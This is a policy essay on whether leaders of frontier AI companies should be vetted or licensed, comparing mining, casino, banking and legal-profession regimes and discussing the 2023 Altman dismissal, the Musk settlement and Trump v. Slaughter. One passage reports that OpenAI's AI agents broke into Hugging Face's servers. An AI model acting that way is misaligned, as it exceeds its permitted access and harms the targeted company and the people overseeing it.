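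The exemption for existing managers suggests a way to test whether the examination made mines safer. If it did, a colliery should have had fewer accidents after its first examined manager replaced an unexamined one. A historian with good local records could check this across hundreds of mines, although a new manager would often have arrived with new equipment, which could also have reduced accidents.

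Certificates did not prevent disasters. In October 1913 an explosion at Senghenydd in Wales killed 439 miners and a rescuer, the worst accident in British mining history. An explosion at the same colliery had killed 81 in 1901. By 1913 the law required machinery that could reverse the underground airflow, and the mine had not installed it by the deadline. Magistrates fined the manager, who had to hold a certificate, £24 for breaking the rules, and the company eventually paid a £10 fine.

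An examination for AI leaders could copy the attractive parts of this system. The mining boards tested practical knowledge that every manager needed, and their members included working miners, whose lives were at stake. Existing managers kept their jobs, which made the change easier to accept but delayed any benefit by years. That delay was tolerable in coal mining, where men managed pits for decades, but it would be much harder to defend in AI, where the current leaders may be the ones who make the dangerous decisions.

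### Casino executives in Nevada

Nevada has one of the most intrusive vetting systems for business leaders anywhere. Gangsters controlled many of its casinos in the 1950s, and the state wanted to keep them out without losing the industry. Anyone who wants to own or run a large casino there must show good character, honesty and integrity. The applicant bears the burden of proof, so the state can reject her if it still has doubts, without proving that she is a criminal.

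The Gaming Control Board investigates first. Its agents go through years of tax returns and bank statements, ask about business partners and friends, and interview people who know the applicant. The investigation can take many months, and she pays for it. The board then recommends a decision to the Nevada Gaming Commission, which has the final say. If the board recommends refusal, the commission can approve her only by a unanimous vote. She may ask to withdraw her application if it is going badly, but the authorities don't have to let her.

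The commission can require anyone with significant influence over a casino to apply for approval, whatever their job title. Anyone who acquires more than 10 per cent of the voting shares in a casino company normally has to apply too. If the commission finds a person unsuitable, the company must cut its ties with them or risk its own licence, and the person has to give up their shares. Applied to AI companies, these rules would deal with a controlling founder far more firmly than a rule that covers only listed posts.

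Nevada learned some of this from its dealings with Frank Rosenthal, a professional gambler with links to organised crime who in practice ran the Stardust casino in the 1970s. The state's gaming commission refused him a licence in 1976, and Nevada's supreme court held that judges could not review the refusal. Rosenthal stayed on as the Stardust's entertainment director and hosted a television show there, until the commission ruled that he needed a licence for that job too.

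The authorities had also been fooled about the owner. In 1974 they licensed Allen Glick, a young property developer with a clean record, who bought the Stardust with a loan from a trade union's pension fund. Mafia bosses had arranged the loan and were taking cash from the counting room. Glick later testified that they had given him orders. Investigators had examined Glick, the named applicant, but missed the danger posed by the people behind him.

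Regulators were sometimes more lenient with famous applicants. When the billionaire Howard Hughes began buying casinos in 1967, Nevada licensed him although he would not appear in person. State officials did not meet him until 1973, in London. Nevada badly wanted his money, so it was in a poor position to insist that he appear. A government that wanted to keep a leading AI company in the country might be similarly lenient.

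By the late 1980s organised crime had lost its hold on the big casinos, so the system's main aim was achieved. It is unclear how much the vetting contributed. Federal agents bugged the gangsters' conversations, and juries convicted several of the Mafia bosses who had been stealing from the Stardust. Nevada had also stopped requiring every shareholder in a casino company to have a licence, a rule that had kept out most large public companies. From the late 1960s only important shareholders needed one, so hotel chains could buy the casinos with ordinary finance instead of the Mafia's money.

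Nevada can now revoke an executive's licence for conduct in office. Scott Sibella, a former president of the MGM Grand, pleaded guilty in 2024 to failing to report a gambler's suspicious transactions, and the state's gaming commission revoked his licence that December. Nevada moved much more slowly against Steve Wynn, the industry's best-known founder. In 2018, after he had held a licence for decades, newspapers reported accusations of sexual misconduct, which he denied. His company paid Nevada a $20 million fine because executives had known of complaints and not investigated them. Wynn did not settle with the state until 2023, when he agreed to pay $10 million and stay out of its casinos.

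Nevada's test is well suited to finding money from gangsters, which leaves traces in bank accounts, loans and friendships that an agent with enough time can follow. The same methods would work well on an AI leader who was secretly in debt to a foreign government. They would show much less about a leader who is honest and solvent but far too confident that his model is safe.

### What the more effective regimes share

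There is no good evidence that approving leaders prevented disasters under any of these regimes. The regimes do differ in whether an authority can keep out a person it knows to be unsuitable. Nevada and the British bank regulators can exclude someone, and that person cannot get around the decision by moving to another firm in the industry. The NHS test left the decision to employers, and people pushed out of one hospital got jobs at another.

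Part of the difference is how much the people approving applicants could learn about them. British banks must tell one another about past disciplinary action, and Nevada's investigators can demand an applicant's private papers, while hospitals often had only a polite reference. Even with a strict standard, an AI authority could approve the wrong people if former employers were free to say nothing.

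Bank supervisors, mine inspectors and Nevada's agents also keep watching the business after they approve its leaders. This probably matters, but it can't be enough, since inspectors visited NHS hospitals and nursing homes too. It also makes the value of approval harder to judge, because good inspectors may be preventing most of the harm themselves, and a leader's misconduct may never be discovered if the inspectors are bad.

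The cases suggest that approval regimes are better at excluding people for things they have already done than at recognising who will do harm for the first time. Glick had a clean record, Staley passed the banking regulators' checks, and the Senghenydd manager had to hold a certificate. An approval scheme for AI could reasonably be expected to stop someone dismissed for falsifying safety tests at one developer from taking charge of safety at another. After a century and a half of approving leaders, it is still unclear whether such a scheme could prevent the first falsification.

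## Would a different leader change what an AI company does?

A regulator that could recognise every dangerous candidate, even one with a clean record, would still achieve nothing by keeping them out if the people who got the jobs instead made the same decisions. It would also achieve little if the rejected candidates kept their power in some other way.

Economists have good evidence that leaders affect how companies and countries perform, though none of it concerns AI safety. Removing a powerful leader is harder than it appears from the law, as OpenAI's directors found with Sam Altman and an American regulator with Elon Musk.

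### How researchers separate the leader from the company

A company that hires a bold chief executive may have been planning to take more risks anyway, so comparing firms with bold leaders to firms with cautious ones proves little. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, dealt with part of this problem by following about 500 executives who had each worked for at least two large American firms. They estimated how much each firm would normally borrow, invest or spend on research, given its usual practices, its finances and the year. Then they checked whether departures from these estimates followed managers from one firm to the next.

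Managers often carried their habits from one firm to the next. If a manager's first firm had borrowed one per cent more than expected, the second tended to borrow about half a per cent more than expected. Managers had an especially large effect on acquisitions. The firms made about 0.7 acquisitions a year on average. A manager at the top quartile raised that by 0.44, and one at the bottom quartile lowered it by 0.49.

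Bertrand and Schoar also repeated the analysis as if each manager had joined the second firm three years earlier. Almost all the effects disappeared, so the firms had not started to change before the manager came. But a board may hire someone because it wants a change, and the two economists say they are not measuring cause and effect.

*Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013) looked at chief executive departures that the board had not chosen, such as deaths. Company policies changed no more than usual afterwards. They changed much more when the board had replaced the chief executive on purpose, particularly if it had many candidates to choose from. This suggests that leaders have different styles but that boards pick the style they want. A regulator could veto a reckless candidate, but a board that wanted somebody reckless would then look for the closest substitute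 the regulator would accept.

Large effects in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. In *Good and Bad CEOs* (2024), Jenter, Matveyev and Roth studied 449 deaths of chief executives at listed American firms, 152 of them sudden. Share prices barely moved on average after the sudden deaths, but in a tenth of cases the price fell by at least 13 per cent within four days, and in another tenth it rose by at least 11 per cent. Shareholders seem to have judged the effects of these deaths correctly. Over the next three years, the firms with the worst price reactions failed 8.5 percentage points more often than similar firms, and those with the best reactions failed 5.7 points less often.

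Share prices reacted most strongly to the deaths of founders, falling by about 6 per cent when a young founder died and rising by about 7 per cent when an old one did, possibly because founders have more control and are harder to remove. However, age, length of service and everything else the researchers could measure explained only a small part of the differences between chief executives. This fits the idea that leaders matter, but it counts against any test based on a checklist. People who follow a company closely appear to know things about its chief executive that a checklist would miss, so a regulator would learn more by interviewing them. It would have to ask about safety, though, because shareholders were judging profits.

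Illness offers another way to measure a leader's effect, because the company keeps the same chief executive and only loses their attention for a while. *Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) found that profits and investment suffered when a chief executive was in hospital. The damage was greater in growing firms and in industries that depend on skilled staff, and AI developers fit both descriptions. Absences of other senior executives did not have similar effects, which is a reason to start any vetting scheme with the chief executive. But the sample, nearly 13,000 Danish companies according to INSEAD (2020), consisted of small and medium-sized firms. The study also measured the effect of a leader's temporary absence, which isn't the same as the effect of replacing them.

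The most useful comparison may be with governments. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied 57 national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents. The timing of such deaths has nothing to do with the economy, so any unusual change in growth afterwards is probably due to the change of leader. They compared growth in the five years before each death with the five years after, and checked whether the change was larger than normal for that country. Their estimates imply that replacing an average leader with one better than about five-sixths of leaders would raise annual growth by 1.5 percentage points.

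Almost all of the effect leaders had on growth came from autocracies. The deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect, while autocrats had the strongest effect where no political parties or legislature restrained them. In China, growth averaged 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and 5.9 per cent after he died.

A founder with most of the votes and a compliant board is closer to the autocrats in this study than to the democratic leaders. The finding also partly supports those who would rather build strong institutions than look for leaders of good character, because a leader's character matters less where institutions work than where nobody has built them yet.

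Jones and Olken's method has two limits that matter for AI. They found no unusual change in wars after a leader's death, but wars are rare enough that they could have missed a change, and AI catastrophes would be rarer. Their test would also find nothing if each leader resembled the last, even if leaders had enormous power. Heads of frontier developers tend to come from the same few companies and have similar beliefs about the technology, so if one replaced another and nothing changed, the reason might be that they were too alike.

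There is also a theoretical reason to expect leaders to matter in AI. Dessein and Santos, in *Managerial Style and Attention*, argue that managers have limited attention and focus it on what they already understand. In a complicated business, small differences in expertise can therefore lead to very different behaviour. A chief executive who came from sales might check the number of users every day and safety reports once a quarter, without deciding that safety was less important.

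### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's six directors included Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. The other four were its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. On Friday 17 November these four dismissed Altman. The company said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2023) that his lack of candour with the board was "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities." They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company a few hours later.

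The board first put the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, in charge. On Sunday it replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch, who had said in September that he wanted AI development to go much more slowly. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then offered Altman a new research team to lead and said it would hire OpenAI's staff. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Sutskever signed it too, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. By late Tuesday night Altman had agreed to return under a new board that included only D'Angelo from the four directors who had dismissed him.

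The staff had several possible motives. Many admired Altman, and the board had not told them what he was supposed to have done. They were also about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the chaos at the company put that deal at risk.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose review concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the review, the old board dismissed him because of a breakdown in trust, not because of worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale also found that the directors had not conducted a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to answer their concerns.

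Two months later, Toner said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She said the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also accused Altman of lying to other directors to get her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that was more favorable to Anthropic's approach to safety than to OpenAI's. Bret Taylor, the chairman of the new board, said he was disappointed that she was still revisiting the matter, and cited the review and the staff's support for Altman.

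The dispute returned in April 2026, when The New Yorker published a long investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. It drew on memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the reporters' description of the material as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations." The reporters talked to more than 100 people. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, they said they had found no single decisive piece of evidence, but that most of their sources felt they could not rely on what Altman told them. The allegations included hiding some of his financial interests and misleading some directors and executives about the safety tests a product needed.

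The day after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at his house, Altman published a blog post calling the article inflammatory. He also apologised to people he might have hurt. According to the journalist Kotova, he admitted many mistakes and said he was not proud of his fear of conflict or his behaviour in the confrontation with the old board. He had told the reporters that he tended to be a people-pleaser and had changed over time. Farrow, who spent a year on the story, did not accept the darkest descriptions of him.

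These allegations deserve to be taken seriously because so many people made similar ones. But Amodei and Sutskever now run companies that compete with Altman's, and Toner lost her board seat in the dispute. No court or regulator has tested all of the claims, and the law firm came closest to doing so.

### What an outside test could have added

An outside examiner would probably not have known Altman better than the directors did. Sutskever had worked with him for years, and Toner had sat on the board since 2021. A test in 2019, when Altman became chief executive, would have come too early to cover anything Toner later complained about.

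A better questionnaire would not have helped much either. Toner said the board took so long to act because Altman could always give an innocent-sounding explanation for each incident. A regulator that examined the incidents one by one might also have found each too small to justify refusing him a licence. It would have needed a rule about patterns, such as a limit on how many times a chief executive may correct what he has told the board before somebody investigates.

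A regulator's main advantage over the board would have been authority. The four directors were legally entitled to dismiss Altman, but they lost because he and nearly all the staff could move to Microsoft and continue their work there. If he had needed a personal licence and a regulator had suspended it, Microsoft could not have put him in charge of an equivalent team, assuming the rules also covered Microsoft. The staff's threat to leave would then have been much weaker. Suspension would also have allowed time for the full inquiry that the board never held.

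Even if Altman had got his licence back, he would have had a proper hearing and his critics would have seen the reasons for the decision. The case therefore supports an official process after a serious complaint more than an initial test.

A regulator would have faced the same pressure from staff and investors as the board did. Backed by a clear law, it could have held out longer than four directors, but a government that wanted the company to succeed might not have let it.

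### Whether staff can restrain a leader

The 2023 revolt showed that an AI company's staff can overrule its board. They used that power to bring a leader back, and it is less clear that they can use it to stop one. Farrow told WNYC Studios that people at OpenAI had once threatened to resign over an idea, allegedly discussed by the company's leaders, of offering its technology to competing governments, including China's and Russia's. OpenAI said this was only one of many ideas it had considered. The company did not carry out the idea, but the threats may not have been the reason.

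Staff who care most about safety are usually a small minority. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team working on how to control very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." OpenAI disbanded his team, and he moved to Anthropic. By resigning, he informed the public of his concerns but left OpenAI with one fewer critic on its staff.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story republished by ABC News, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say what the information was.

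The three give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, an independent evaluator it had brought in after its AI agents broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on promises to ensure that advanced AI can still be monitored, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety above its short-term interests. The letter also said the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

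Outsiders cannot tell from this who is right. A company needs to be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, and an employee with a genuine safety concern can still break a sensible rule. But if the researchers' account is accurate, leaders were able to dismiss people for helping an outside check work. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, colleagues who heard little about the reasons may become more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

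A vetting authority would have an interest in settling such a case, because it would rely on staff to report what leaders do. It could read the investigation in confidence and question both sides. If a leader had punished honest contact with an evaluator, the authority could count that against his approval. It could also clarify the rules for the remaining staff by saying so if the researchers had broken a reasonable one.

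In 2023 more than 700 OpenAI employees acted together with a job offer from Microsoft, and many had money at stake in the same outcome. The three researchers in the other episode had none of these advantages. Staff are therefore a strong check on a leader who threatens the interests of nearly everyone at the company, but a weak check on one whose risky decisions make staff richer.

### Removing a founder who keeps control

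Altman had no controlling stake in OpenAI and came back because people wanted him. Musk's position at the carmaker Tesla was stronger because he was also its largest shareholder, with about a fifth of the shares. In August 2018 he wrote on Twitter that he was considering taking the company private and had "funding secured." The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued him the next month, saying he had misled investors, and asked a court to ban him from serving as a director or officer of any listed company.

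Two days later they settled. Musk had to give up the chairmanship for three years and pay $20 million, and Tesla paid another $20 million. Tesla also had to appoint two new independent directors and supervise his public statements about the company. He admitted no wrongdoing and stayed on as chief executive. In 2023 a jury found him not liable to investors who had sued over the same posts.

The settlement removed very little of Musk's power. Robyn Denholm, already a director, became chair, but Musk told a television interviewer that December that, as the largest shareholder, he could call a vote and get whatever he wanted. In February 2019 the regulator accused him of breaking the agreement by posting a production forecast without a lawyer's approval. He denied needing approval, and the two sides settled again, with a more detailed list of subjects that a lawyer had to check.

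The regulator had reasons to be lenient. Tesla's shares fell by about 14 per cent the day after the regulator sued Musk, so removing him would have hurt the investors it was trying to protect. When the regulator's chairman, Jay Clayton, announced the settlement, he acknowledged that a company's success may depend on particular people. Any vetting scheme faces the same problem, because removing a leader does more harm the more he matters to the company. Regulators will be most tempted to compromise over the people whose conduct has the greatest effect.

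An AI regulator that copied the Musk settlement would remove the founder as chairman but leave him in charge of training and releasing models. It would do better to decide which powers are dangerous and remove those. For example, it might let the founder remain the company's public face and chief fundraiser but require someone else to authorise the release of new models. It would also have to limit the founder's voting power so that he could not dismiss that person.

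### Whether competition would force the same choices

The most serious objection to vetting leaders is that competition leaves them little choice. A chief executive who spends an extra three months on safety tests may lose customers and researchers to a company that doesn't. Investors may then replace her with someone who will release products sooner. On this view, all chief executives of frontier developers behave alike, because those who behave differently don't last. Bertrand and Schoar describe the general theory, in which firms with similar technology and markets make similar choices whoever runs them.

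There is some evidence for this in AI. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Shear favoured going slowly, and nearly all the staff were ready to leave during his three days in charge. But that is weak evidence, because they were angry about Altman's dismissal and might have rejected anyone the old board chose.

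Toner and McCauley themselves argued in The Economist, in an article Hetzner quotes, that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives." That is hard to reconcile with the hopes behind dismissing Altman. If the pressure for profit would override any company's good intentions, a more honest successor would have made much the same decisions but told the board the truth about them.

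Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026 is evidence for both sides. The company refused to let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon called Anthropic a national security risk, and OpenAI quickly made a deal to replace it. Marantz said Altman had publicly supported Anthropic's limits while privately negotiating for the same contract. Altman said OpenAI's agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force.

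Anthropic and OpenAI compete in the same market but made different choices about the Pentagon, and Anthropic lost a lot by its choice, so competition had not dictated what its leaders did. But the Pentagon still got its AI. Replacing a company's leader may change what the company does without changing much in the world, if a rival is ready to do what the company refuses. How much changed here depends on how far OpenAI's terms differed from the ones Anthropic wanted, and on whether anyone enforces OpenAI's terms.

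A scheme that covered every domestic frontier developer would partly avoid this problem. If all eight companies in the earlier example had cautious leaders, each could wait a little longer with less risk of falling behind, because the others would be waiting too. But the scheme would not bind foreign developers, and even cautious leaders might hurry if they didn't trust one another.

Competition also constrains some companies more than others. If a developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival, its chief executive can choose to spend six more weeks on tests and still release the model first, but with a lead of only a week, the same delay would let the rival release first. Leaders should therefore matter most at the company that is furthest ahead, which is also the one most likely to encounter a new danger first.

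Researchers could test the argument by measuring decisions instead of profits. They might record how many weeks each developer spends testing a finished model, what share of its computing power goes to safety research, and how often it delays a release after a bad result. If competition explains nearly everything, these figures should change when rivals release models and stay much the same when a leader leaves. If leaders matter, a company's figures should change after its head of research leaves, even if its rivals' behavior does not. That person's habits should also appear at the next company they join, as borrowing habits did among the executives Bertrand and Schoar studied.

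Deliberate changes of leader would be misleading evidence, for the reason Fee and colleagues found. A board that wants faster releases will hire someone who promises them. Illnesses and sudden deaths would be better evidence, but there will be very few among chief executives. Researchers could include the heads of individual model teams, who are more numerous and change jobs more often but have less power. The companies would have to share their internal records, which a regulator could require.

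If competition decides most of what these companies do, excluding a risky candidate will rarely be justified. But this argument applies mainly to decisions about speed. A chief executive loses almost no time to her rivals by telling her directors truthfully which tests a model has passed. The complaints against Altman were mostly about candour. Competition is therefore a much better argument against testing leaders for caution than against testing them for honesty.

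## Who would decide, and how the power could be limited

Even if a test covered only honesty, someone would have to decide whether a chief executive had misled her directors or simply left out a detail. That decision could end her career and change who controls one of the world's most powerful companies, so politicians and competitors would have reason to interfere.

### Four possible judges

The judge could be a government agency, a self-regulatory organisation, a professional body or the company's own board.

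| Judge | What it knows | Whom it answers to | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Whatever it can legally demand, including former employers' files, but often little about the technology | The president or a minister, the legislature and the courts | Officials punish critics, or go easy on a company the government needs |
| Self-regulatory organisation | How all its member companies work | The companies that pay for it, and the agency above it | The largest companies get rules that suit them |
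| Professional body | Good technical practice, and complaints about its members | Its members | It protects members' business and has no hold over leaders who never joined |
| Company board | How the leader behaves from week to week | Shareholders, who may include the leader | The leader picks the directors or outlasts them |

A company's board sees the most of how its leaders behave, but it may be the easiest body to overrule. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, and he returned as chief executive within days. A scheme could use both a board and a regulator, as British banking does.

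A self-regulatory organisation would be weaker in AI than in finance. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can offend any one of them with little risk to its budget. If eight frontier developers funded an AI equivalent equally, rejecting one developer's founder would put it in conflict with the source of an eighth of its budget, though compulsory fees would help.

The organisation might also need government approval to exclude anyone. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought a private body probably could not use so much government power by itself. If the same reasoning applied to banning a chief executive, the government would have to review the ban first, which would bring back the politics that self-regulation is meant to avoid.

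Professional bodies have a long record of protecting their members' business. Most members of North Carolina's dental board were practising dentists, and the board sent at least 47 letters telling non-dentists to stop whitening teeth, after dentists complained mainly about their low prices. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that competition law applies to such a board unless the state actively supervises it. Deborah Rhode had similar doubts about lawyers disciplining themselves. Levin recalls that in the 1980s Rhode wanted California to move discipline from the state bar to a new public agency.

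### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changed

One clear advantage of a government agency in the United States used to be that Congress could make it independent. Commission members served fixed terms, and the president could dismiss them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without accusing either of misconduct, and Slaughter sued.

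Slaughter lost her case in June 2026, when six of the Supreme Court's nine justices held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president must be free to dismiss officials who exercise executive power. They overruled a 1935 precedent that had protected FTC commissioners. The ABA Journal describes the dismissals as part of a wider campaign to replace perceived liberals with loyalists. The FTC should have five members from both parties, but the National Law Review notes that it was left with two, both from the president's party.

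An agency that licensed AI leaders would probably fall under the new rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court counts making binding rules and deciding cases within an agency as executive power, and a licensing agency would do both. If the agency's head refused to withdraw the licence of an AI leader who had criticised the president, the president could appoint a new head who would. The threat of dismissal might be enough, since the Court recognised in an earlier case, quoted in *A President Unbound*, that the power of removal has a "coercive influence" over officials.

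The Federal Reserve is an exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided on the same day, the Court let Fed governor Lisa Cook keep her job while she challenged her dismissal over alleged false statements on mortgage documents. According to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*, the justices relied on a tradition of protecting monetary policy that goes back to the first national banks. A new AI agency would have no such tradition.

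The *Slaughter* ruling applies only to the federal government. California could still create a licensing board whose members the governor could not dismiss at will, if the state constitution allowed it.

### A threat of jail

Trump says his administration has already changed one AI leader's behavior by threatening jail. In a CBS interview broadcast on 8 November 2026, he said someone had reported a person for "doing something bad with AI." *Trump Claims His Administration Threatened to Jail AI Executive* (Yildirim, 2026) quotes his account of the warning that followed: "Do you like the color orange?" Trump said the warning also told the person to kiss his wife and children good night because he was going to jail in the morning. According to Trump, the person led "one of the big" AI companies, probably hadn't meant any harm, and afterwards "totally changed everything."

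Nobody has confirmed the story. EconoTimes' *Trump Says Jail Warning Changed Unnamed AI Company Leader's Behavior* (2026) notes that Trump did not identify the leader, company, conduct, caller or date, and that the interview mentioned no investigation. He may have exaggerated, or the warning may have stopped something dangerous. But he told the story as an example of how the government can manage AI risks, and it doesn't include a rule the leader had broken or a record anyone could check.

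On 14 September, Trump had claimed in a post that his administration had stopped AI "people", including Dario Amodei, from doing bad or potentially bad things. It is unclear whether he meant the same incident. He also wrote in the post that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT." Amodei had just called for slower development, and Edelson (2026) reports in *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions* that Trump attacked him and other executives who wanted regulation.

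A licensing law would give a president who wants to punish an AI executive a less visible way to do it. Prosecutors can't jail an executive without a crime to charge and, if he fights the charge, a jury to convict him, but an official may be able to hold up his approval just by repeatedly asking for more documents.

Presidents can already hurt AI companies without a licensing law. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 followed a tip-off from Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, according to Masnick (2026). Amazon also develops its own AI models. A vetting authority would also receive tip-offs from companies with mixed motives, and would have to investigate the serious ones without letting a rival control the timing. Fair procedures might make presidents less tempted to improvise threats, but would leave their other powers in place.

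Outsiders often can't tell whether a regulator is enforcing the rules or punishing a critic. In October 2020 Jack Ma, who controlled the Chinese payments company Ant, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later the authorities halted Ant's stock-market listing, which would have been the largest ever, and in 2023 he gave up control of the company. The regulators had real concerns about Ant's lending, so it is still unclear how much the speech contributed to either outcome.

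### Whom vague character tests kept out

American lawyers have had to meet a vague character standard for about a century. Rhode traced its history in *Moral Character as a Professional Credential* (1985). Much of the early pressure for stricter tests came from alarm about immigrants from eastern Europe. In the Depression, lawyers also had an economic reason to keep newcomers out. Rhode called the requirement a "cultural showpiece" and wrote that it had excluded "women, minorities, adulterers, radicals, and bankrupts" as well as former felons. *Racism, Social Control, and the Regulation of Bar Admissions* (2022) adds that Jews, immigrants and people of colour were shut out sometimes by the character test and sometimes by rules on education and licensing.

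The meaning of good character changed with the fears of the time. In the 1950s, Illinois refused to admit George Anastaplo to the bar because he would not say whether he was a Communist. He was a wartime Air Force navigator who had done very well at law school. The US Supreme Court upheld the refusal in 1961. In 1978, Florida's bar examiners asked the state's supreme court whether a gay applicant could have good moral character. The judges said he could, but their opinion, reproduced in UMKC School of Law's *Good Moral Character*, covers only his orientation and leaves open what would happen to someone who had acted on it.

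Rhode found that 41 per cent of jurisdictions had rejected no applicants on character grounds, and that the overall rejection rate was about 0.2 per cent. A test that rejects so few people may still do harm, because those it rejects may be the unpopular ones, and it may deter others from applying.

Secrecy makes this kind of abuse hard to detect. Levin reports that eleven states still publish no character standards and that most committees don't publish their decisions. In the 1970s a member of one New York committee objected that it would "ruin the mystique of the committee" to release figures showing how rarely it rejected anyone.

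An AI law might require a leader to have "a responsible attitude to the technology." Successive administrations could use that phrase against executives on opposite sides of a dispute, such as whether to slow AI development. AI leaders can afford better lawyers than a young immigrant could in 1930, but a standard this vague would give those lawyers little basis for challenging a decision.

### Ofcom and the Murdochs

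Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, had to decide in 2012 whether a scandal involving a powerful executive made his company unfit to broadcast. In July 2011 the public learned that journalists at the *News of the World* had hacked the voicemail of a murdered schoolgirl. The newspaper belonged to Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation, which also owned 39 per cent of the satellite broadcaster BSkyB. Murdoch's son James chaired both BSkyB and the company that published the newspaper.

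By law, Ofcom must remain satisfied that anyone who holds a broadcasting licence is fit and proper. Politicians pressed it to act, and in May 2012 a parliamentary committee declared, by six votes to four, that Rupert Murdoch was "not a fit person" to lead a major international company.

Ofcom published its decision that September, after 14 months. It found that James Murdoch's handling of the scandal "repeatedly fell short of the conduct to be expected of him," but that the evidence so far did not show deliberate wrongdoing. BSkyB itself had a good record of following the broadcasting rules, and Ofcom let it keep its licences. Murdoch had already stepped down as chairman but was still a director.

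Ofcom resisted the pressure and gave its reasons in enough detail for both sides to dispute them. It helped that ministers could not simply dismiss its board for reaching a conclusion they disliked, as a president now probably could at a comparable American agency.

But Ofcom was judging the company, so its only real options were to rebuke Murdoch or to take away the licences of a broadcaster with about ten million customers. Murdoch returned as chairman in 2016. If he had needed a personal licence, Ofcom could have barred him from the post for a few years while the channels stayed on the air.

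### Capture by the industry

A regulator can also end up serving the companies it regulates, which economists call capture. The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* cites critics who warn that the plans from Hassabis, Altman and Amodei could entrench their own companies, because those companies already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a heavy certification process and start-ups do not.

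The best evidence on who gains from personal licences comes from ordinary trades. *Occupational Licensing* (2015), a White House review of the research, found that stricter licensing was linked to significantly higher prices in nine of 11 studies, with estimated increases of 3 to 16 per cent. It was linked to better quality in only two of 12 studies.

*A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2023) compared occupations that some states license and others don't. Licensing raised wages and reduced employment. Customers valued licensed workers more, which made up for about four-fifths of the higher prices. After counting the benefits, Kleiner and Soltas estimated a net loss equal to about 12 per cent of what the occupation was worth to workers and customers together.

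Licensing has a better record in at least one job where mistakes killed people. American states and cities began to license midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) used those differences and found that licensing reduced maternal deaths by roughly 7 per cent.

The findings on prices hardly matter for the 96 senior posts in the earlier example. If each leader earns $10 million a year and a shortage of approved candidates raises their pay by 15 per cent, the eight companies would together pay an extra $144 million a year. That is less than 2 per cent of the $8 billion they would have to spend on research to meet the threshold that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested, which is too little for customers to notice.

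The findings on entry are more relevant. Excluding five hairdressers barely affects the price of a haircut, but excluding five AI leaders could prevent a ninth developer from starting, or stop the existing ones from hiring a safety chief from the nuclear industry. Very few people would also be qualified to serve as examiners. Most people who can judge a head of model training have worked for one of the eight companies or might like to, so examiners should be barred from joining those companies for two years after leaving the regulator, even if that made recruitment harder.

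To get a licence, midwives had to learn practices that doctors already knew would save lives, such as keeping their hands and instruments clean. AI developers have far fewer proven precautions, so licensing their leaders would probably do less to improve quality.

Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group, told The Verge that the licensing plans put to the Senate in 2023 could become "some sort of superficial checkbox exercise." She feared that companies would say they had their licence and knew the harms, then carry on as before without "any real liability" when their systems went wrong. She was talking about company licences, but the NHS test for hospital directors became much like the checkbox exercise she described. Her criticism applies much less to a scheme that leaves approved leaders fully liable than to one that replaces liability.

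### Legal limits on the tests

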